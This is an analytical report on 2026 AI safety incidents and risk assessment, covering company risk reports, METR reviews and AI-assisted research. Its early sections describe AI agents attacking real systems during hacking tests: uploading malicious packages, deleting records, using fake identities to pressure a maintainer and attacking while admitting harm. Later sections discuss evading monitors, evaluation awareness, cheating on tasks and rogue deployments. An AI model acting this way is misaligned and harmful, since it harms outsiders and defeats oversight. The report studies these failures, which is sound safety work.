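Finding all four known incidents is a fairly weak test of the search. A search that catches each incident with probability d catches all four with probability d⁴, which is about 5 percent when d is 0.47. The result is therefore compatible with a search that misses about half of all incidents. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it ran the search, which made them easier to find than incidents of an unfamiliar kind.

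All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and none of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to access. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

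Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its task, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts after concluding that it was working on a replica of the whole internet, but stopped when it realised that the accounts were real. When Anthropic reran the incident from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, which suggests that it stopped partly by luck. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that case in depth.

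In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have relied only on "what Claude said it believed". It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing its task.

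Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown single computer outputs from the incident without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely than the original model to recognise a real system. This is some evidence for the bias, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the original model had been told that it had no internet access, and anyone who believed that would need more evidence to change their mind. The edited reruns are more convincing because the model admitted in them that people might be harmed and carried on.

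Anthropic also admitted that its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no solution within the permitted bounds. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The failure was common enough that a handful of trials would have exposed it if anyone had thought to test this scenario.

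### The UK institute's case

On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a machine that was running a hacking test. The institute had run one challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

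In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker, and nobody had bypassed a barrier to get it. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look unsolvable within bounds. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

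Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, alongside the institute's investigation. The assessment called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise.

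During long tasks, software condenses an agent's history into a summary, and the agent continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue, with another AI simulating the internet, and separately asked it whether attacking would harm anyone. With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still attacked every time even with all 16. When the summary also contained a section with an instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

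Since these reruns were simulated, Mythos 5 might have attacked because it could tell. Its answers to direct questions count against that explanation, but a question about harm may make a model more cautious. Mythos 5 gave the right advice about its own attack but continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, that limits the hopeful result in *Teaching Claude Why*, where training a model to give good ethical advice greatly improved its own conduct.

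Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic attributes the improvement in its newer models to better training. Both explanations could be true. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but this doesn't show how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

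### Alignment, control or test design?

People who disagree about what "alignment" means can still ask what would have prevented each incident. If a clear statement of what was off limits would have stopped the agent, the main fault lies in the test. An agent that continues despite such a statement is misaligned, at least with its instructions. Control failed if the barriers and monitors meant to stop the agent did not.

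| Incident | Alignment | Control | Test design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Failed: agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and joined it | Failed: agents got past their isolation, and monitors were not running | Contributed: many tasks were impossible |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Failed: it kept attacking as the evidence of harm grew | Failed: the internet connection was open by mistake | Contributed: the prompt was wrong about internet access and set no bounds |
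| Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's test | Partly failed: it never checked whether the target was authorised | Failed: the same mistake | Major cause: the target had a real company's name |
| UK institute | Failed, judging by the simulated reruns | Weak: access was deliberate, and nobody was monitoring the runs live | Contributed: some prompts made the task look unsolvable |

The Opus 4.7 case shows how the causes can be separated. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often, so better instructions might have prevented much of the damage. Similar additions hardly affected Mythos 5. For the Hugging Face incident, it would be useful to run the same agents on solvable tasks only. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these, so impossible tasks were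 clearly important. But people also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work, usually without knowing it, and they need the agent to report that it is stuck.

Control failed most thoroughly at OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. An alert exposed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind of attack.

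After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked its first three incidents, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to hack anything. These findings are good news for customers but less reassuring about developers' own laboratories, where the most capable models run first and where, in these cases, the safeguards were off. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

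UK AISI treats alignment and containment as separate lines of defence. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. By that standard, finding that Mythos 5 was badly misaligned does not excuse the people who left it connected to the internet.

### Why a count of incidents says little

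It is tempting to count incidents and see whether the number falls from year to year. But the number on record is roughly a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = runs with an opportunity × chance of misbehaviour per run × share detected and disclosed

The number of publicly reported incidents can rise even as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a million risky runs in one year, agents misbehave in 1 run in 100,000, and staff detect and report 20 percent of cases. The public hears of two incidents. The next year, agents are half as likely to misbehave in each run, but there are four million risky runs and staff detect and report 80 percent of cases. The public now hears of 16 incidents.

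Anthropic's count rose from three to four because its staff found more transcripts, and the added incident was older than the other three. A fall in the count can be misleading too. After its incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The pause and the tighter access would reduce the number of incidents even if the models stayed the same, while the monitoring could increase the number that people notice.

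Incident rates per run are comparable only if the runs gave agents similar opportunities to misbehave. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about one in five of its runs at the institute. Anthropic's first search found misbehaviour in about 1 run in 23,500, and its four incidents amount to about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. But most of those 481 million transcripts gave Claude no chance to attack anyone. The one-in-five rate is also unreliable because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

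It isn't obvious what to count. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident, or 700 if each participating agent is counted separately. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 were at most 3.5 percent of all the agents launched, but nearly 60 percent of those that used the message board.

A model with no recorded incidents may have had few chances to cause one. The other five models the institute tested took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them. The institute did not name these models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. With about nine runs each, the rule for clean tests gives an upper limit of 28 percent on the failure rate, which is above the rate observed for Mythos 5. Later models may not face the same test. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing, according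 to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Disclosure also depends on incentives. METR says it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. If the public treats every disclosure as proof that a company is unusually dangerous, the companies that search hardest and publish most will look the most dangerous.

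Simulations avoid some of these problems because the testers control the number of opportunities. In one such test, UK AISI studied GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that later cheated least in Gray Swan's ranking, and found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). But models may notice that they are in a simulation, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns of the Mythos 5 incident.

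Incident counts would be more useful if developers also published how many runs gave agents an opportunity to do harm, how many of those runs they searched, and how well the search works. They could test the search as AuditBench tests audits, by planting invented incidents of many kinds in their logs and counting how many the search finds.

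## Company risk reports and their outside reviews

Test scores, audits and incident records each cover part of a system's behaviour, so somebody eventually has to judge how dangerous the whole system is. In older industries, the operator often does this in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic publishes a looser document called a risk report, assessing the catastrophic risk its own models pose. METR, an outside organisation, has reviewed several of these reports.

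### How a safety case works

The safety case is best known from Britain's offshore oil industry. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation to a regulator, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Operators now had to explain why their own platforms were safe instead of only following a list of rules, and the regulator could reject the explanation.

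A safety case's top-level claim specifies the system, its use and the conditions. For the hospital's booking agent, the claim might be that the agent's actions will not cause any patient to wrongly lose a place on the waiting list in the coming year. The argument divides this into three smaller claims: the agent can remove a name only if a clerk approves, the clerks reject wrongful removals, and the agent has no other way to change the list. Each smaller claim needs evidence. The database's access settings support the first and third, and a trial in which managers mixed wrongful removal requests with genuine ones supports the second.

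A defeater is a fact that would invalidate the case. It may contradict a claim directly, as when a patient disappears from the list, or it may only remove the claim's support. For example, if managers ran the trial on a quiet day, but clerks approve everything unread on busy days, the trial provides very little evidence, even though no patient has been harmed yet. Careful authors look for the second kind of defeater because the first may appear only when an accident happens.

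*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for a document that Anthropic's policy committed it to writing for more capable future models. That document, an "affirmative case", would explain how Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The pilot estimates the existing level of risk but does not argue that this risk is below a level fixed in advance, so Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report and avoided the term "safety case".

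The difference matters most when the risk is high, because a safety case that reaches that conclusion has failed, while a risk report that reaches it may be excellent. Someone still has to decide what to do about the risk. A company also has less reason to hide awkward evidence when it is estimating a risk than when it has to prove its product safe, although it still has some if it sells the product.

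### From "very low" to "low"

The pilot report appeared in October 2025 and described the risk as it stood that summer, mainly from Claude Opus 4. It covered sabotage risk, the risk that misaligned actions a model takes on its own initiative contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues rated this risk very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think this was sufficient, so they also examined each of the most likely routes to catastrophe. An internal team and METR both accepted the rating but doubted some of the arguments. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

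In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended the approach to the whole company, including models that only its staff could use. It again rated sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". The argument centred on Claude Opus 4.6 and had four parts:

1. Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals.
2. Its alignment assessment, a collection of tests and audits, had found no evidence of such goals.
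3. Opus 4.6 could not have undermined that assessment.
4. The model's limited capacity for hidden reasoning and long tasks would make ambitious harm very difficult.

Anthropic then considered eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model deliberately doing safety research badly or tampering with the training data of later models. It prioritized sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2 percent to 3 percent.

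Anthropic also concluded that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society. It both estimated the risk and decided that the risk was worth taking, whereas an oil platform's operator has to satisfy a regulator with its safety case.

In an April update, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than for previous models. The next full report, published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, raised the rating to "low". By then the most capable models were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily.

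Anthropic attributed the change in its risk rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The new rating therefore seems to reflect lower confidence more than proof of greater danger. Neither rating gives a probability, so a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose fiftyfold.

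Besides the bad news about misalignment, the report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes this as more serious than the new rating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he was impressed that Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. But his approval depends on the assumption that the company had not left out the worst of them.

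### Splitting the risk into three

The August report replaced the four-part argument with eight numbered claims and a formula. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how they fit together. The quantity to estimate is the expected catastrophic harm that misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5 and Model 2 would cause and nobody would prevent. Anthropic first sets aside harm through any pathway outside the original eight, and misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately. It argues separately that both are small. The remaining harm can come from three kinds of misalignment:

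- *Known misalignment* is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to expect, for example because people have already seen it.
- *Unknown pervasive misalignment* is severe, would affect behaviour across a wide range of inputs, and has not come to light.
- *Unknown context-dependent misalignment* is also severe and undiscovered, but appears only with particular inputs.

In simplified notation, the formula is

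H = H_known + H_pervasive + H_context,

and each of the three terms is a product:

Hᵢ = P(misalignment of kind i exists) × (expected harm if it exists and nobody intervenes) × P(mitigation fails).

Most of the numbered claims say that one of these factors is small.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nobody intervenes | Chance that mitigation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
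| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

The following example of the formula uses invented numbers and, to keep the units simple, defines "harm" as the chance that the misalignment leads to one particular catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | Exists | Leads to catastrophe if nobody intervenes | Mitigation fails | Product |
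|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 20% | 1% | 10% | 0.02% |

The total is 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,250. Pervasive misalignment is by far the least likely of the three here, yet it accounts for more than half of the total because it would be so dangerous and hard to contain. With numbers like these, work on the misalignment people have already seen, such as cheating on tasks, could reduce the total by at most one eighth.

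### How much rests on Claim 1

Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", is missing from both tables because it isn't about any one factor. Anthropic defines covert capabilities as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that people rely on to evaluate a model and limit the harm it does. Several of the other claims rest on the inference that something is probably rare because nobody has observed it, so *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls Claim 1 the most important in the argument.

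Absence of evidence counts only if evidence would probably have turned up. Suppose someone thinks at first that there is a 5 percent chance of pervasive misalignment, and oversight would miss it 10 percent of the time. If a sound model never raises a false alarm, a clean record lowers the chance to

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%,

which is the figure in the table of invented numbers. If the model could undermine oversight so well that people would miss the misalignment 90 percent of the time, the same clean record would lower the chance only to about 4.5 percent.

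Mitigation would also fail more often, because people can't stop what they don't notice. Suppose it failed 90 percent of the time against pervasive misalignment and 50 percent against the other two kinds. The three products would become 0.05, 0.81 and 0.10 percent, for a total of 0.96 percent, twelve times the original estimate. Even a 10 percent chance that Claim 1 is wrong would more than double the original estimate, to about 0.17 percent.

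Anthropic therefore needs evidence for Claim 1 that does not depend on models being open with their testers, because a model that could undermine oversight might also do badly on purpose on tests of that ability. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by training copies of a model to do as well as they can on such tests, or by planting flaws in models, as in AuditBench. The best tool's success rate there, 58 percent, is far below the 90 percent in the example. But Anthropic also monitors how staff use its models, so its oversight as a whole may do much better.

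Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists four limitations: stronger covert capabilities than expected, sudden changes as models grow, more evaluation awareness than Anthropic believes, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find or more harmful than expected. Figures for later models make the limitation about evaluation awareness look more pressing. A forum essay by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an internal measure of how often a model treats an audit as a test and lets this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. The essay says Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes as a result, or in which direction, and without one nobody can tell how far to discount a good audit result.

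### Weaker links

Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", rests on four supporting claims, each weaker than Claim 3 itself. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each support a rating of "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately misaligned training and a review of the actual training each support only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can together justify a stronger conclusion if they can fail independently. But the arguments from earlier models and from the assessment both assume that people would have noticed severe misalignment, so both would be weaker if Claim 1 were false. The Hugging Face attack had also made Anthropic less confident in the argument from experiments.

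Another supporting argument is that a model is very unlikely to behave in a misaligned way in use if nothing similar appeared in training. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* challenges this kind of assumption. If one agent acquired an ambitious long-term goal while working, it would have a reason to pass the goal on to other agents through the material they share. Redwood considers this the most plausible route to consistent hostile behaviour in current AI, though still quite unlikely, because models are poor at long-term planning. The agents on the Hugging Face message board spread a plan among themselves, but they were trying to finish a test and had no larger aim. The case is therefore stronger evidence that agents can spread goals this way than that doing so would lead to consistent hostile behaviour.

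Anthropic's argument about mitigation relies mostly on harmful attempts being repeated. It expects that a model causing reversible harm would try more than once, that monitoring would cover many of the attempts and detect at least one, and that staff would then act. If monitoring had an independent 50 percent chance of catching each attempt, it would miss five in a row only about 3 percent of the time. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single irreversible act, for which Anthropic makes a separate argument. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", in less than a page, and its case depends mainly on the model not being pervasively misaligned.

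*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* also finds fault with the two parts that Anthropic set aside. Anthropic argues, roughly, that the eight pathways are enough because it thought hard and found no others. It also argues that deliberate engineering would be difficult and that few people would want to do it. Both claims may be true, but a list of dangers people have thought of can't show how much danger lies outside it.

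Anthropic's rating may be justified even if Claim 1 is doubtful, because a catastrophe requires a model to do many difficult things correctly, and Anthropic argues under Claim 4 that its current models are not capable enough. Redwood Research makes a similar argument in a post on the April update. It considers present alignment assessments not critical because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This is a reasonable ground for a low rating today, but it weakens as models become more capable, which is when people will most need the assessments.

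### What METR made of the Opus 4.6 report

METR's most detailed published verdicts concern a separate report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026, which used the same four claims and eight pathways as the company-wide report. METR also reviewed a revised version from 3 March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed fully about five of the pathways and mostly about the other three, but was less comfortable with the four general claims.

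| Claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's view | Quality of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agrees | Significant issues |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agrees | Sufficient |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agrees | Significant issues |

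The claim that METR was uncertain about most closely resembles August's Claim 1. Five months later, Anthropic based much more of its argument on that idea and applied it to more capable models.

METR had two major objections. First, the alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough. It relied heavily on artificial scenarios, without a thorough study of how the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. It had also missed some minor misbehaviour found elsewhere, so METR suspected that similar problems remained undiscovered. Second, Anthropic had offered very little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR did not expect to detect dangerous new abilities reliably.

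Two narrower objections are just as important. The first is that Anthropic looked mainly at reinforcement learning as the source of dangerous goals, although they might also arise in pre-training or from training on examples. The second is that it never said how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion. In safety cases, such evidence is called a defeater. Because Anthropic didn't specify any, a critic who finds another case of cheating can't tell whether it matters.

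METR read a draft of the internal review and the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also sent more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed its mind. For example, it learned that an automated check had failed to run on 4 percent of the training tasks, but that people had looked over those tasks. It also learned that one sabotage test had methodological faults and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability as a result, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

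METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which was sensible evidence at the time. By then, an early version of Opus 4.6 had already carried out a break-in during a test in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it in September. The break-in doesn't contradict what METR wrote, since it didn't happen in public use, but neither organisation's assessment took it into account.

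### The reviews of the August report

METR reviewed the August report in two parts, with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Nikola Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any of the text, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the reviewers doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

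The other part concerned the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that it upsets the balance of power or makes the remaining risks harder to manage. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic would begin to worry if the pace of progress doubled compared with the time before AI assistance. Anthropic reported that it had not reached that point, though with less confidence than before.

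Disagreement about the warning matters even when both sides agree about the danger, because a company needs to notice the warning before the danger arrives. An earlier dispute over the subject arose in May, when METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the same section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion could still have been correct, but readers would have had to take it largely on trust.

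The reviews also arrive late. METR published its two verdicts on 20 October and 5 November, both more than three months after the date the August report covered. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. A review of July's models helps readers judge Anthropic's methods, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to trust the models available in November.

### Means, motive and opportunity

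METR has also assessed risk without starting from a company's own argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and the results of an exercise in which a tester worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses.

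METR used all this to judge whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. As in a criminal investigation, it assessed means (the harmful actions agents are able to take), motive (whether they might attempt such actions) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). A rogue deployment requires all three, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them.

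URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises the findings. On means, it reports that the agents could complete software tasks that would take a person two days or more. On motive, METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment, and 16 percent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. On opportunity, monitors caught more than 80 percent of attempts in artificial scenarios.

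The 44 incidents show that agents sometimes act against instructions to reach a goal, though cheating on a hard task is very different from wanting to operate outside human control. METR's question is only whether agents might attempt to escape that control, and the incidents are enough to answer it. A count of incidents is weak evidence of how often agents would try.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust, so the companies could probably have shut them down once they looked. METR expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially in the following months. The attack on Hugging Face in July fits the definition of a rogue deployment only loosely, since OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but it is close to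 what METR had said was possible. The attack doesn't refute Anthropic's February rating of the risk of catastrophe as "very low", because that rating is compatible with serious incidents that fall far short of catastrophe.

### Two methods, and the independence of the reviewers

Anthropic tries to estimate the total expected harm from its own models through eight pathways. METR's report covers four companies, but it considers only whether one kind of event is possible and doesn't estimate expected harm. According to URIBurner, the report excludes indirect ways of undermining human control, which would seem to leave out several of Anthropic's pathways, such as a model doing safety research badly on purpose.

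The two methods also rest on different premises. Anthropic relies heavily on the absence of severe misalignment, which it infers partly from not having seen any. METR grants that agents might have a motive to start a rogue deployment but relies on their inability to sustain one. METR's premise is easier to check, because people can measure agents' abilities more directly than their motives. But it will stop being true as models improve, as METR acknowledges. A longer-lasting argument needs evidence about agents' goals, which brings back the problem with Claim 1.

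The two methods also differ in independence, although neither is fully independent. Some of the reviews in the August report, such as Claude's own assessment of it, would not satisfy an outsider on their own. METR is a separate organisation, but it depends on companies for access, and the terms have varied.

| METR's work | What it could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Withdraw silently, or redact its own non-public information, but not block the report |
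| August report, misalignment section | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| August report, automated R&D section | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had |

Silent exit meant that a company could leave the pilot for any reason, without public notice, at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked what METR found. A company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the four that stayed may give too favourable a picture of the industry. METR probably had to offer something like this to persuade companies to join.

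METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to the main conclusion, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems right as long as reviews are voluntary. The omissions would matter more to someone choosing between companies than to someone worried about AI in general.

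Anthropic has improved the terms of outside review in two ways. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. On 15 October, it announced that six people from METR would get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it could not veto their published analysis. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article by the editor of a Japanese news site, reports that the six also received company hardware and a place to work.

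A company without a veto can still keep most of the evidence private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on this much deeper access, and METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since a faster race could be dangerous. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

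## Combining the evidence when AI does the research

METR's assessment of Anthropic concerned how much AI speeds up AI research in general. Agents also do some of the safety research, so more and more of the evidence in a risk report may come from AI systems closely related to the ones being assessed. Some researchers have wanted AI to help with safety research for years, because they doubt that people can solve alignment without it.

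### A modest first aim

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, published *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He suggested that researchers build a system that helps them find better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve the problem once and for all. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (Leike, 2022), published that September, described the aim as a system "sufficiently aligned" to do more alignment research "without causing harm or grabbing power". This is a lower bar than Carlsmith's definition of success, since the system need not be superintelligent.

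Leike saw two ways to keep all future AI aligned. Alignment research could stay permanently ahead of AI's capabilities, or somebody could find a complete solution. That solution would include a formal theory of alignment, a fair process for working out people's values, training methods, and a proof that the finished system satisfies the theory. He expected researchers to keep alignment research ahead until they found a complete solution, but did not know whether either was possible. Staying ahead would mean slowing capabilities research, which he expected to be prohibitively difficult, or using enough computing power for automated alignment research.

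His optimism rested partly on the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that this was true of many tasks, including alignment research. It is certainly true of some tasks, since a student who could never have found a proof can often check it line by line.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. New figures published under the same title on 18 November show that in October, agents finished 46 percent of tasks without human help when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

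Agents' success depended heavily on the task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models are only one possible reason for the improvement.

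People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers criticise the agents' judgement and complain of "AI slop". They credit people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discuss, but say OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The evidence from Anthropic is similar. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and results are poorer on less clearly defined work. Epoch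 AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the organisation's own work and none met its standard for employees.

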